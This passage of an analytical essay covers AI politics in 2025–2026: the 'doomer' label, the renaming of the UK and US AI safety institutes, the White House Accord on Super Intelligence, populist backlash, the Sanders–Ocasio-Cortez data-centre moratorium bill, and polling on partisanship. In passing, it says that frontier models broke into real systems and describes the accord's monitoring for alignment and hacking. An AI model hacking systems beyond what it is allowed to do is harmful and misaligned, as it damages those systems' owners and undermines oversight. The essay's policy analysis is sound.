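The insult "doomer" entered election politics in 2025. When Leading the Future launched that August, one of its stated goals was to counter "doomer" voices who wanted to regulate AI before it became too powerful, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). In November, Sacks blamed public distrust on a "Doomer Industrial Complex", applying the word to a funded organisation rather than a pessimistic person. Others tied the insult to older partisan fights. The Dossier's *The Same Prophets Who Sold You Climate Doom* compares warnings about AI to warnings about the climate, and blames both on the corporate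 media and liberal politicians.

By spring 2026, opponents were linking the word "doomer" to violence. After someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home, OpenAI's Chris Lehane and other industry insiders blamed incendiary rhetoric from "doomers". A Substack account in the alleged attacker's name had posted about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares on how superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity. That is a reason for people who write about extinction to choose their words carefully, but it isn't evidence that they are wrong, let alone evidence against the lawmakers and company executives who get the same label for supporting safety reports.

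"Doomer" is useful as an attack because it describes a temperament rather than a policy. It can cover both Yudkowsky, who wants the most advanced AI work to stop, and Amodei, who runs one of the companies doing it. Because it covers such different people, the replies differ too. Open Philanthropy told Roytburg that its work was nonpartisan and that it expected AI to bring enormous benefits as well as "unprecedented risks". Adelstein responded to the complaint about rich donors. He said that some AI developers themselves see a few per cent chance of human extinction, and that wealthy people agreeing "isn't an argument against it".

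### "Safety" leaves the names of government bodies

In 2023, the British and American governments endorsed the word "safety". Britain hosted a summit on AI safety that November and set up an AI Safety Institute. President Biden's administration established an American one the same month, according to NBC News' *Trump administration cuts 'Safety' from AI Safety Institute*.

Two gatherings later, in Paris on 11 February 2025, Vice President Vance began his speech by saying, "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety." He had come to talk about "AI opportunity", according to the transcript in The Spectator's *Read: JD Vance's full speech on AI and the EU*. He later said that the AI future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety", and he called for building power plants and chip factories, as The Washington Times (2025) reported. The United States then did not sign a joint statement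 that more than 60 nations signed, the Associated Press (2025) reported. The speech is the best piece of evidence for the camp view, because a senior politician rejected the word itself in front of world leaders. But Vance also said that this did not mean "all concerns about safety go out the window", according to Hodges (2025), in *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda*. He objected to European-style regulation at least as much as to testing AI for dangers.

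Three days after Vance's speech, Britain's Labour government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In the government's announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said that the institute's work "won't change". It would study chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The announcement also included a new partnership with Anthropic, which suggests that the government was not trying to distance itself from the safety camp.

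Ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of the Commons science committee that risks might come from "the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them, and that Britain must not ignore this. So the institute kept working on loss of control, the safety field's most distinctive worry, and explicitly left bias to other parts of government. The AI ethics side of the 2023 quarrel had more reason to feel abandoned than the safety side. The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of AI companies, saw the change as a turn towards using advanced AI in defence.

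The American renaming was more openly political. On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained that national security had long served as a pretext for "censorship and regulations". The center's duties include guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments.

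The statement also lists work similar to the old institute's. The center would make voluntary agreements with AI developers and lead evaluations of risks from cyberattacks, biological threats and chemical weapons. It would also look for backdoors and "covert, malicious behavior" in adversaries' systems. Unlike Kyle's letter, the statement doesn't mention the possibility of American models escaping control.

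Early readings of the change differed. MacKenzie wrote for Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that favours AI safeguards, that the "core mission" continued under a new name (*Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*). Carvao (2025) thought the name marked a real shift from long-term risk and public accountability to speed and global competition. The center's list of duties supports MacKenzie's view that its work continued, as far as testing is concerned, and Carvao's view that its purpose had changed. In 2025 it was reasonable to expect Carvao's reading to prevail, because the new center could not compel companies to do anything.

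### What the administration did in 2026

The following year is a harder test for the view that "AI safety" has become the name of one political camp. If "safety" were only the cause of the Trump administration's opponents, the administration should have rejected the policies along with the word.

Instead, in June 2026 Trump signed an order on AI "innovation and security", directing a group led by the National Security Agency to design a framework under which developers give the government access to new models for up to thirty days before release. De Mooy (2026) criticises its secrecy in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*. Participation is voluntary, but the reported terms are demanding. According to Fortune (2026), models under review would be kept in high-security environments with detailed access logs, and even the company's own employees might have limited use of them. Earlier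 proposals for governing AI had often overlooked what companies do with a model before they release it.

On 12 June, the Commerce Department also used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as a licensing system in practice. Few safety campaigners had expected such strong action from this White House.

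The withdrawal can be read as part of a feud with Anthropic, but a feud can't explain why the government also asked OpenAI to limit a release. Trump had already barred federal agencies from using Anthropic's products and called its leaders "Leftwing nut jobs", the Bull Moose Project notes, and his defence secretary had designated the company a risk to the military's supply chain. Anthropic sued. A government that wanted to punish the company might well use export controls. But OpenAI, whose president was a major funder of Leading the Future, also limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request.

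Then, on 29 September, the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and OpenAI's president, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers. Companies should monitor their most advanced models during training and deployment, have an internal team check that the controls work, hire an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee all this. The monitoring is meant to cover "alignment", the safety field's term for whether an AI system does what people intend, and to prevent models from hacking into other systems.

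The accord created no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the accord as Washington's answer to an alarming run of safety failures. Amodei, who signed it, called it only "a start". Sacks, still advising Trump, took it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility for safety.

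The administration rejected the word but adopted much of the substance, mainly testing for threats to national security and checks by outsiders. It did not adopt the binding, public rules that safety groups demanded. Public First's best-known donor had paid to promote transparency, and an unpublished testing framework is close to the opposite. The accord does allow that laws may eventually make sense, but for now a company that breaks its promises risks only embarrassment. Opposition to "AI safety" did not stop Republicans from using safety measures once models started breaking into real systems, but it probably affected who got the credit and whether anyone could enforce the result.

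The industry's side still uses the word "safety" too. Leading the Future endorsed three Democrats in May 2026, and Axios' *Scoop* (2026) quotes its promise of a national framework that "protects the safety of kids, users and communities". The group's leaders seem happy to use the word as long as it isn't associated with the people they call doomers.

On the day of the accord, Trump also signed *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an order that requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that the order defines the new term as whatever the law already calls artificial intelligence. Trump has called people who still say "artificial intelligence" "the enemy". California's Democratic governor, Gavin Newsom, responded by ordering state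 agencies to keep the old term, and the Democratic congressman Ted Lieu predicted that Congress would do the same. In this case, the choice of words became a sign of political loyalty within days, without any disagreement about policy.

The term was also an odd choice, because researchers and companies use "superintelligence" for a system that surpasses the best human minds in nearly every field, which many safety campaigners want to prevent. Senator Bernie Sanders called for a ban on superintelligence in early December. As the administration uses the word, that would mean banning all AI, including spam filters. Federal agencies have followed the order unevenly, and some of their web pages use both terms. Trump said on 4 December that he preferred "super" to "artificial", then added that the technology might sometimes be "too super" and that people would have to be a little careful with it.

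## The case that anger at AI companies is displacing AI safety as the political cause

A third view of AI politics is that the fight over the word "safety" is secondary, because voters who are angry about AI are mostly angry about jobs, their children, electricity bills, nearby data centres and how rich the technology's owners have become. On this view, people who fear losing control of AI can join that cause, but if they don't, politicians will write the rules without them.

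According to the September 2026 edition of Gage's guide, the AI populists think most people are open to the technology but not to the oligarchy, corruption and climate costs that come with it. They take surveillance, deepfakes and job losses seriously as harms, and also use them to recruit people to a larger campaign against concentrated wealth. Gage writes that "safety" now means preventing extinction to some factions, ending discrimination by algorithms or protecting children to others, and regulatory capture to the tech right. A politician can therefore promise AI safety without meaning anything the original research field worked on.

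### Anger on the left

Guardrails Alliance says it wants to make AI money "politically toxic". If accepting help from AI executives loses candidates more votes than the executives' advertisements win, candidates will refuse it, and the industry will lose much of its influence over Congress. Curi reported that the only Democrat among the group's October targets was Jimmy Gomez, a California congressman who faced a democratic socialist. The group is small. Constantin (2026), in *Guardrails Alliance*, described it at its June launch as a $5 million super PAC, but by September Gage counted only $742,000. Its largest donor, at $200,000, was an OpenAI employee.

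A boycott campaign called QuitGPT is working towards the same goal with a pledge that asks politicians to refuse money from the super PAC Leading the Future. More than 50 groups have joined, including the climate campaigners Sunrise and the campaign-finance group End Citizens United. QuitGPT's *Bleeding the Future* accuses the fund's donors of seeking military contracts, unlimited data centres and a ban on state AI laws. It treats catastrophe as a matter of liability, alleging that donors want legal immunity if their AI kills hundreds or thousands of people. The page is imprecise in places. It says "ChatGPT & Palantir" built the super PAC, but the backers it names are individuals, including OpenAI's president and a Palantir co-founder.

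In *A generative election*, the technology journalist Brian Merchant (2026) applied this view to the November vote. He counted data centres, AI and "tech oligarchs" among the biggest losers, but conceded that most voters were almost certainly talking about other things, such as prices, corruption and Donald Trump. He argued that voters see AI as part of the same problem and know that inequality, the data-centre boom and billionaires' attempts to buy elections "are linked". Adam Kovacevich, who runs the Chamber of Progress, a tech industry group, pointed out that AI and data centres had the lowest rating of five issues in an exit poll, at 23 per cent. Merchant replied that this was really high.

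If voters do see AI as part of a wider problem with wealth that angers them, a separate poll question on AI will understate how much it matters to them. But that also makes Merchant's claim hard to disprove, and a vote against oligarchs gives a new Congress very little guidance on which AI rules to pass.

Not everyone on the left believes the warnings that safety advocates would bring to a coalition. Jacobin's *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (2026) reports that many dismiss them as "criti-hype", criticism that exaggerates AI's power and so helps the companies selling it. The essay disagrees and argues that unions and government regulators should confront the dangers together. In *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, Wimbish and Dayen (2026) favor using existing law over raising new alarm. They suspect that Anthropic and OpenAI could have a financial motive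 for a slowdown, because both are burning through investors' money.

### Anger on the right

Populist conservatives have an older grievance against the same companies. In their view, "woke" managers ran the big online platforms for years. Many populists never trusted the technology executives who later joined Trump. *MAGA's Transhumanist Tension* (2025), in the conservative magazine *Chronicles*, calls the partnership an "alliance of expedience" and predicts that its tensions will end in a violent break.

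Data centres gave these conservatives a local cause. Humans First, a self-described grassroots conservative group, campaigns for an "America First AI policy". Its chair, Amy Kremer, has long been active in the Tea Party, the anti-tax movement that disrupted the Republican Party after 2009. Its spokesman, Chris Barron, wants Republicans to "get their heads out of the sand" about data centres. He presents this as loyalty to Trump, who he thinks will eventually understand what his base wants. Axios' *AI scrambles the political map* (2026) also quotes a source who said that nobody in the group had access to or influence in the White House.

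Some conservatives accuse Humans First of being a left-wing front. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* interviews one of its organisers, Alex McCoy, whose title, Head of Left Coalition, helps their case. The title doesn't fit well with the group's description of itself, though an organisation trying to unite both sides would need someone in that job. Anger at AI companies doesn't depend on this one group. In Festus, Missouri, voters threw out half the city council over a data centre.

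Republican leaders are less free than Democrats to take up the cause. Leicht argues in *AI & Jobs* that turning against AI would break the alliance between the tech right and Trump's populists, while Democrats can simply accuse Republicans of selling out workers. Even so, Weigel (2026) found in *The year tech started losing* that candidates of both parties were warning about the industry by August. He thought voters wanted someone to protect "what they have — jobs, homes, time".

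### An old division or a new one

The political scientist Kyle Saunders has argued since January 2026 that AI will mostly activate existing divisions, as trade and immigration did. Those issues became partisan without creating new coalitions, because people fitted them into loyalties they already had.

Kyle Saunders argues that in 1960 the two parties were divided mainly by economics, with labour on one side and capital on the other. By 2024, the best predictor of a person's side was education, with graduates leaning Democratic and people without degrees leaning Republican. In *AIPolitics 18*, he maps politicians, donors and activists by their views on AI and finds that these views cut across the parties. Bernie Sanders and LinkedIn's Reid Hoffman both oppose Trump but are far apart on AI. The Republican senator Josh Hawley sounds a lot like Democratic anti-monopoly campaigners, although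 they want to break up companies and he wants to change the law that shields online platforms from lawsuits. Saunders warned that his map described elites and not voters, but he wrote in his headline that AI had "bisected" the country's main political divide.

The economist Arnold Kling objected to the headline. He thought AI mattered to basically one group, the college-educated core of the Democratic Party. Even there, he argued, it would become part of what he calls the "Omnicause", a bundle of activist causes that already includes opposition to Trump, to immigration raids and to Israel. He attributed the hostility to AI's effect on the value of a degree, and predicted that by 2028 anyone who praised AI at the Democratic convention would be "booed out of the hall".

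Replying in *AIPolitics 19*, Saunders agrees with Kling about ordinary voters but argues that the split among elites is real and could still spread. He thinks this could happen if graduates come to feel that AI makes their main qualification worthless, or if households revolt over who pays for data centres' electricity. To support the first possibility, he cites polling from the spring in which about 20 per cent of Democrats viewed AI favourably and 56 per cent unfavourably, while Republicans split evenly. But he admits that older, whiter Democrats drive those numbers and that younger ones, who have more at stake in their degrees, are slightly more favourable, which is the opposite of what his theory would lead us to expect. He adds that some of the hostility is simply dislike of Elon Musk and other owners. There is better evidence for the electricity route, which began in conservative, rural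 places.

These arguments lead to testable predictions. Kling's is the booing. Saunders borrows another from Andy Hall, who expects a populist backlash when unemployment rises by about two points and the public has a clear story that AI is to blame. Saunders says he will have been wrong, and the split only "a donor-class spat", if either route opens and voters still do not divide over AI within an election cycle or two. Local votes against data centres in November suggest that the electricity route may already be open.

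If Kling is right, opposing AI will become one more thing people expect of a good Democrat, and AI will probably never create its own political identities the way Brexit created Leavers and Remainers. The broader claim, that anger at companies is pushing safety aside, would be doubtful if candidates won votes by warning only about loss of control, or if Congress passed binding rules for the most advanced models without adding anything about jobs or household bills. The White House's actions in 2026 are already some evidence against it. After models broke into real systems, an administration close to the industry asked for monitoring and outside auditors, neither of which data-centre protesters had demanded. Populists can fairly answer that the companies' promises were voluntary, which is roughly what populists would expect without pressure from voters.

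### Whether safety advocates should join

On 21 March 2026, protesters marched in San Francisco under the name Stop the AI Race. Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry* calls the march the largest AI safety protest in American history. Transformer put the crowd at between a few dozen and a couple of hundred.

Some safety advocates want a wider coalition because of numbers like these. McCoy argues that Congress will act on AI one way or another, and that organised groups will decide what the law contains. He describes jobs, surveillance and data centres as "symptoms" of a small set of executives gathering enormous power with nothing to restrain them. He thinks people who fear extinction are describing the same problem from another angle. John Sherman runs a nonprofit that explains extinction risk to the public. His main concern is extinction, but he says advocates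 must "take side roads to get to the destination".

Some of the field's most prominent figures have begun to engage with populists. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who once treated public persuasion as a distraction, met Sanders in February. According to a hostile account, *AI and the Anti-AI Movement are Threats* (Greenfield, 2026), the Future of Life Institute brought Sanders, the teachers' union leader Randi Weingarten and Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon to a "Pro-Human Assembly" in Washington in September. Populist language can backfire. The Center for AI Safety parted with Sherman within weeks of hiring him, after clips surfaced in which he said the "proper reaction" to the AI race was to burn down the laboratories. He said he regretted the words.

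Leicht, who wants to keep frontier safety out of the headlines, expects safety advocates to lose control of any coalition they join. He points out in *Press Play To Continue* that workers, environmentalists and critics of big technology firms all have more supporters and stronger lobbies than people worried about catastrophe. When the partners have to compromise, he expects them to give up what the safety advocates want: "You'll get a pause, but perhaps not the export ban". A similar left-right alliance defeated a ban on state AI laws in 2025, but he thinks that worked because it is much easier to agree on stopping a law than on writing one. Understanding AI notes that local campaigners often focus on water use, a problem some safety advocates consider greatly exaggerated, and that they may lose interest once they have stopped the data centre in their own neighbourhood.

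Neither McCoy nor Leicht thinks the safety movement is strong enough to win a popular fight alone. Leicht concludes that it should avoid such a fight and protect its best assets, which are its experts' credibility and the public's vague support for regulation. He would start with transparency and reporting rules, then build a supervised market for outside assessments, and finally pass narrow laws to fix the problems the assessors find. The outside auditors in the September accord fit his second step. McCoy would say that experts and vague public support cannot make a company do anything it has not already agreed to.

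Brad Carson of Public First has not joined the populists, but he cites them as a warning to the White House. He told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the White House was taking a risk by betting so heavily on limited regulation: "If they don't get that, plan B is Bernie at the moment."

### What a data-centre moratorium would do

"Bernie" referred to a bill to pause the building of new data centres, which Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced on 25 March 2026. The demand for a pause came from outside the AI safety movement. In December 2025, more than 200 groups led by the environmental organisation Food and Water Watch had asked Congress for a federal moratorium on data centres because of their effects on electricity bills and the climate, according to *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters*.

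The findings in Sanders's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* also raise the fear of extinction. They quote Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a "10 to 20 percent chance" that AI wipes out humanity, and cite a call by Hinton and Yoshua Bengio to prohibit superintelligence. The findings also list the net worth of five billionaires.

The bill would halt the building or upgrading of any site used for AI at scale, and of any site that draws more than 20 megawatts and has densely powered or liquid-cooled equipment. The halt would last until Congress had passed laws that met a list of conditions and expressly ended it. Sorting the main provisions by who wants them shows how far the two causes overlap:

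| Provision | For people who fear loss of control | For people angry at the companies |
|---|---|---|
| No new or upgraded AI data centres | Slows the growth of computing power | Protects bills and neighbourhoods at once |
| Government approval before AI products are released | Close to their central demand | Protects consumers, workers and privacy |
| Shared wealth and policies to prevent job losses | Little bearing on the risk | A central demand |
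| No higher bills or environmental harm, local consent, no subsidies, union jobs | Little bearing on the risk | A central demand |
| No AI chip exports to countries without comparable laws | Essential, or development moves abroad | Little direct benefit |

The first two rows are common ground, but they leave gaps that matter mainly to the safety side. Companies could keep training more capable models in the data centres they already have. The approval rule applies to products before release, so a laboratory could still run a dangerous model internally. The export rule has a different problem, which is that it requires laws comparable to the whole list, so an ally with strict model testing but no rules on union jobs might not qualify.

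Suppose the bill became law, and two years later the companies offered to pay for their own electricity, hire union workers and fund a public dividend in return for an end to the moratorium and a quick, shallow review of new models. Households, unions and town councils would have most of what they wanted, but safety advocates would have lost their leverage, because a later Congress can drop conditions that an earlier one set. Leicht fears this kind of deal. But the companies could also offer strict model approval and nothing for workers, and some safety advocates would be tempted to accept. Labour is already divided. Gage notes that the building trades want the construction jobs and resist a moratorium.

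Sanders seems sincere about the danger. Asterisk's *Pausing isn't policy* compares his warnings about AI to his 1982 letter to Ronald Reagan about nuclear weapons, and calls him one of the few politicians to base a moratorium on AI safety. But in a later exchange with readers published by Asterisk, a writer found it "pretty revealing" that Sanders's public statement led with electricity costs, the environment and jobs.

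The bill was never likely to pass, but its proposal for a data-centre moratorium spread. New York became the first state to impose one, through a one-year executive order from its Democratic governor, Kathy Hochul. By August, Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026) reported, candidates across the political spectrum were calling for state-level pauses on data centres, while Democrats who might run for president avoided Sanders's call to pause AI itself. This roughly matched Leicht's prediction that moderates would adopt the popular parts and drop the catastrophic risks. But less than a year earlier, when Sanders first proposed a data-centre moratorium, most Democrats who answered questions about it had rejected that too.

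## Whether voters divide by party over AI risk

American voters hardly divide by party on how worried they are about AI. They divide more on whether they want rules for it, and few rank it among the issues they care about most. Polls often mix these three things, but someone can fear AI and still distrust every proposed law, or want strict rules and never consider them when voting.

### Worry about AI

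In June 2025, 50 per cent of Republicans and 51 per cent of Democrats felt more concerned than excited about AI's growing role in daily life, according to *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025). In 2021, Republicans were more worried than Democrats, only 31 per cent of whom were more concerned than excited. The Democratic share rose to 46 per cent by 2023 and kept rising, while the Republican share fell by nine points after 2023. Donald Trump's return to office may explain some of the Republican fall, but most of the Democratic rise came while Joe Biden was president.

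The parties look further apart in more recent figures. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that in September 2026, 64 per cent of 2,140 adults thought AI was developing too quickly. The share was 76 per cent among Democrats and 54 per cent among Republicans. Republicans may still have been worried about AI, because people can worry about it without minding its speed. Kelly Opp, a Republican in Albuquerque, told Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, that AI would be overused and could make people lazy, but that the speed "doesn't really bother me". Trump had also pushed back against calls for a slowdown, some of which came from the heads of AI companies, so a question about speed was partly a question about his policy.

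In the same poll, about eight in ten adults said that keeping AI under human control, the goal closest to AI safety, was extremely or very important for the government to pursue, with similar shares in each party. Democrats cared more than Republicans about limiting environmental harm, and Republicans cared more about economic growth and competition with China.

Worry about AI varies more with age and experience of using it than with party. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that in summer 2026, 41 per cent of Democrats and 36 per cent of Republicans expected AI's effect on the country over ten years to be negative, a difference that could be due to chance. The gap between adults under 30 and those 65 or older was 17 points. The gap between people who had not used AI in the past month and frequent users was 25 points, though worry may keep some people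 from using it. Democrats were clearly more pessimistic about particular harms, especially to jobs (66 per cent against 50) and the environment (58 against 37).

The share of Americans who fear an AI catastrophe depends on how the poll question is worded. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) describes a September Politico poll in which 63 per cent saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports that in a poll run a few months earlier by The Argument, an online magazine, only 27 per cent thought it likely that AI would cause human extinction. Politico's respondents split over whether the United States should slow down if it might then fall behind, and Trump's voters gave particular weight to keeping the lead over China.

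### Support for rules

The party gap is wider on regulation. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) reports a survey of 1,330 adults conducted in February and March 2026. Sixty-five per cent said the government had done too little to regulate AI, including 77 per cent of Democrats and 53 per cent of Republicans. For independents, the centre gives 72 per cent in its press release but 61 per cent in its full tables, so their figure is the least certain. In June and July, the shares were 80 per cent of Democrats and 58 per cent of Republicans. Both rises are within sampling error, and the gap hardly changed.

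Most of the other Republicans thought the government had done about the right amount. Only 9 per cent of Republicans and 8 per cent of Democrats said it had done too much. The parties therefore disagree mainly about whether current regulation is enough.

Even that disagreement may be partly about Trump. Republicans may be more reluctant than Democrats to answer "too little" because that answer criticises a Republican administration. Anderson and Bishop's figures fit this explanation, since Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI less than Republicans did, but trusted the European Union more.

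*Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) describes an April 2026 survey in which the polling company Change Research asked 2,702 registered voters to choose between stricter AI rules and keeping America's lead over China. Most chose stricter rules. Republicans were more opposed than Democrats or independents, but more of them favoured regulation than opposed it. A year earlier, the company had found majority support in every party for regulation even if it made American companies less competitive globally. The China argument may work better on Republicans than a general appeal to competitiveness, although two surveys a year apart can't establish that.

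Naming politicians widens the gap between the parties much more than naming China does. In its spring survey, the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked whether Kamala Harris would have done better than Trump in eight policy areas. On AI regulation, 73 per cent of Democrats and 8 per cent of Republicans said she would have. The centre treats this 65-point gap as a sign of low polarisation because it was the smallest of the eight. The gaps on immigration, inflation and the economy were 75 or 76 points. That comparison is fair, but the same people were only 24 points apart on whether the government had done too little.

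| Question | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life (June 2025) | 51% | 50% | 1 |
| AI's effect on the country will be negative (June–July 2026) | 41% | 36% | 5 |
| Oppose new data centres in their area (June–July 2026) | 69% | 54% | 15 |
| AI is developing too fast (September 2026) | 76% | 54% | 22 |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI (June–July 2026) | 80% | 58% | 22 |
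| Harris would have handled AI regulation better than Trump (February–March 2026) | 73% | 8% | 65 |

Many people probably have no firm opinion on how either politician would regulate AI, and answer based on which one they like. This may help explain why party gaps were small in the AI Policy Institute's poll, which asked about policies without naming their supporters or opponents.

### A low priority that neither party owns

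In The Argument's poll of 3,008 registered voters, believing that AI will probably wipe out humanity seemed to make almost no difference to whether a voter treated AI as an important issue. Twenty-seven per cent thought extinction from AI likely, but only 6 per cent put AI among their top two issues. Jain reports that a quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but didn't rank AI as a top issue, which leaves about 2 per cent who thought it likely and did rank AI. So roughly 7 per cent of those who expected extinction made AI a priority, compared with 5 or 6 per cent of everyone else. About two-thirds of the voters who ranked AI highly didn't think extinction likely, so they must have had other reasons.

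In other polls from that period, AI was also a low priority. In Echelon Insights' *June 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026), 4 per cent of voters named AI as the biggest or second-biggest issue facing the country, while 46 per cent named the cost of living. Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) asked senior congressional aides in April which three issues would matter most to voters in the midterms, and 6 per cent included AI or data centres, with almost no difference between the parties.

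Much higher figures, such as the 56 per cent who called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, usually come from questions that let people call any number of issues important. Asking people to rank issues is a stricter test, but it can miss an issue that is about to become important. Jain compares AI to abortion. Ending *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that had protected abortion rights nationwide, was unpopular in advance, but polls did not show how badly it would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court overturned it.

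With so few people paying close attention, neither party has convinced the public that it handles AI better than the other. In an NBC News poll of 1,000 registered voters, which The Washington Times (2026) reported in March, Republicans led Democrats on the issue by 20 per cent to 19. Another 33 per cent thought both parties inadequate, and 24 per cent saw little difference between them. In September, Labow found the Democrats ahead by 23 per cent to 21, with 39 per cent trusting neither party. Ortutay and Sanders report that only about half of each party's supporters preferred their own party on AI. The Pew Research Center (2026) found in July that 51 per cent of adults agreed with neither party on AI policy.

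Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* is an exception, reporting a significant advantage for the Democrats that same September. Rasmussen surveyed likely voters, while Labow's figures cover all adults, and such results also depend heavily on whether respondents can answer "neither". For now, the larger number of polls showing a near tie is more convincing.

Politicians may have a good reason for not raising AI as an issue. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when one does. They surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and November 2024. About 70 per cent read a statement by an invented politician that was optimistic, pessimistic or balanced about the economic effects of automation and AI, and the rest read nothing. All respondents then said whether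 politicians should intervene and which of three Change.org petitions, if any, they would sign.

The pessimistic statement raised demand for intervention by 6.7 percentage points, and the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. But willingness to sign a petition fell by 3 points after the optimistic statement and 3.5 after the balanced one, and did not change significantly after the pessimistic one. The optimistic and pessimistic statements mostly moved people who held the opposite view, so they tended to weaken existing beliefs. The effects did not differ by ideology or country. These results give a party little reason to expect that it could divide voters over AI and bring out its own side.

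However, the invented politician had no party, so participants did not learn which side their own party was on, unlike Republicans who hear Trump attack an AI bill. The statements were also about jobs and growth, not loss of control. A smaller follow-up survey about two months later found no lasting effect on policy views.

### How a new issue becomes partisan

In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff examined when a new issue becomes partisan. They argue that four features of a bill can trigger partisan division: the problem its sponsors say it solves, the policy tool it uses, the people who take part in the debate, and the policy area it belongs to.

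In December 2021 the researchers emailed a survey to 7,355 state legislators, and 129 offices in 44 states completed it. Sixty-five per cent of respondents wanted to start regulating AI immediately, with no significant difference by party. The researchers also carried out four case studies of AI laws in Idaho, Illinois and Colorado, following them through hearings, amendments and votes between 2019 and 2022.

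The Idaho case shows how much support for a bill can depend on the problem it is meant to solve. A 2019 bill covered software that estimates whether a defendant is safe to release before trial. Its supporters first warned about racial bias, and opponents denied that the software had any. The Republican sponsor then argued that defendants should at least be able to see inside the "black box". Legislators dropped a requirement to show that the tools were free of bias, kept the one for public access to the data, and passed the bill unanimously. Bail insurers, who lose business when courts release people without bail, helped draft it.

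In Illinois, whether the parties agreed depended on the policy tool. In 2019 both parties supported a law that made employers tell job applicants when AI would analyse their video interviews, and get their consent. Two years later, a small group of Republicans voted against an amendment that required some employers who used AI to report the race of applicants and hires, even though the amendment had no means of enforcement. The survey also found that the parties differed over tools, with 67 per cent of Democratic legislators preferring formal government regulation to lighter oversight, compared with 38 per cent of Republicans.

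Colorado's two laws show how participants and policy area can affect whether legislators divide by party over AI. In 2021, 12 civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups supported a bill on AI in insurance pricing, and 10 insurance associations were among those who opposed it or asked for large exemptions. No academics testified, and the bill passed on a party-line vote. A 2022 bill on facial recognition was more restrictive, yet it won some Republican votes. Six academics supported it, and only two industry witnesses spoke against it. The bill covered schools as well as the police, which kept it from becoming another dispute about policing. Jacobson and colleagues call this "subsystem shopping", or looking for the policy area where a proposal will meet the least resistance. A bill on policing alone would have been a bad choice, since 51 per cent of Democratic legislators but only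 18 per cent of Republicans thought the risks of police AI outweighed the benefits.

These cases make the triggers plausible but don't prove that any one of them decides a vote. The two Colorado bills differed in their witnesses, their subject and the industry they affected, so it is unclear which difference won over the Republicans. The survey had a response rate of about 2 per cent, and the legislators who answered may have been unusually interested in AI. Republicans made up 65 per cent of respondents but only 54 per cent of all state legislators. The researchers studied only bills that became law, so they could not see triggers that killed a bill. The evidence also predates AI companies' well-funded super PACs. Jacobson and colleagues suspect that some early agreement was "pseudo-consensus", in which Democrats accepted a weak rule as a first step and Republicans accepted it to avoid a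 stronger one.

The Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill to halt the building of AI data centres has all four triggers. Neither party is associated with the problem of extinction, but the bill pairs it with billionaires' wealth. A construction ban is a far more restrictive policy tool than Illinois's notice-and-consent rule. The participants are environmental groups and two of the best-known figures on the American left. The conditions for lifting the ban involve energy, labour and environmental policy, where the parties already have opposing positions.

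A sponsor seeking Republican votes could take one part of the proposal, government approval of powerful new models before release, and present it as protection against cyberattacks and biological weapons. Security officials and academics could testify for it. Many Republicans might still refuse because requiring approval before release is strict, but the other three triggers for opposition would be much weaker.

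Republican voters may be less hostile to a moratorium than this analysis of legislators suggests. According to the Annenberg Public Policy Center, the share of Republicans who opposed new data centres in their area rose from 39 to 54 per cent between the spring and summer of 2026. People who oppose a local data centre do not necessarily want a national ban, but a Republican who votes against the bill can no longer assume that voters at home like data centres. Politicians and the public can also hold different beliefs about AI. *Causal Beliefs about the Economic Effects of AI* found systematic differences between 1,100 local politicians in Canada and 5,510 of their constituents in how they expected AI to affect companies, consumers and workers.

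### Ideology and beliefs about winners and losers

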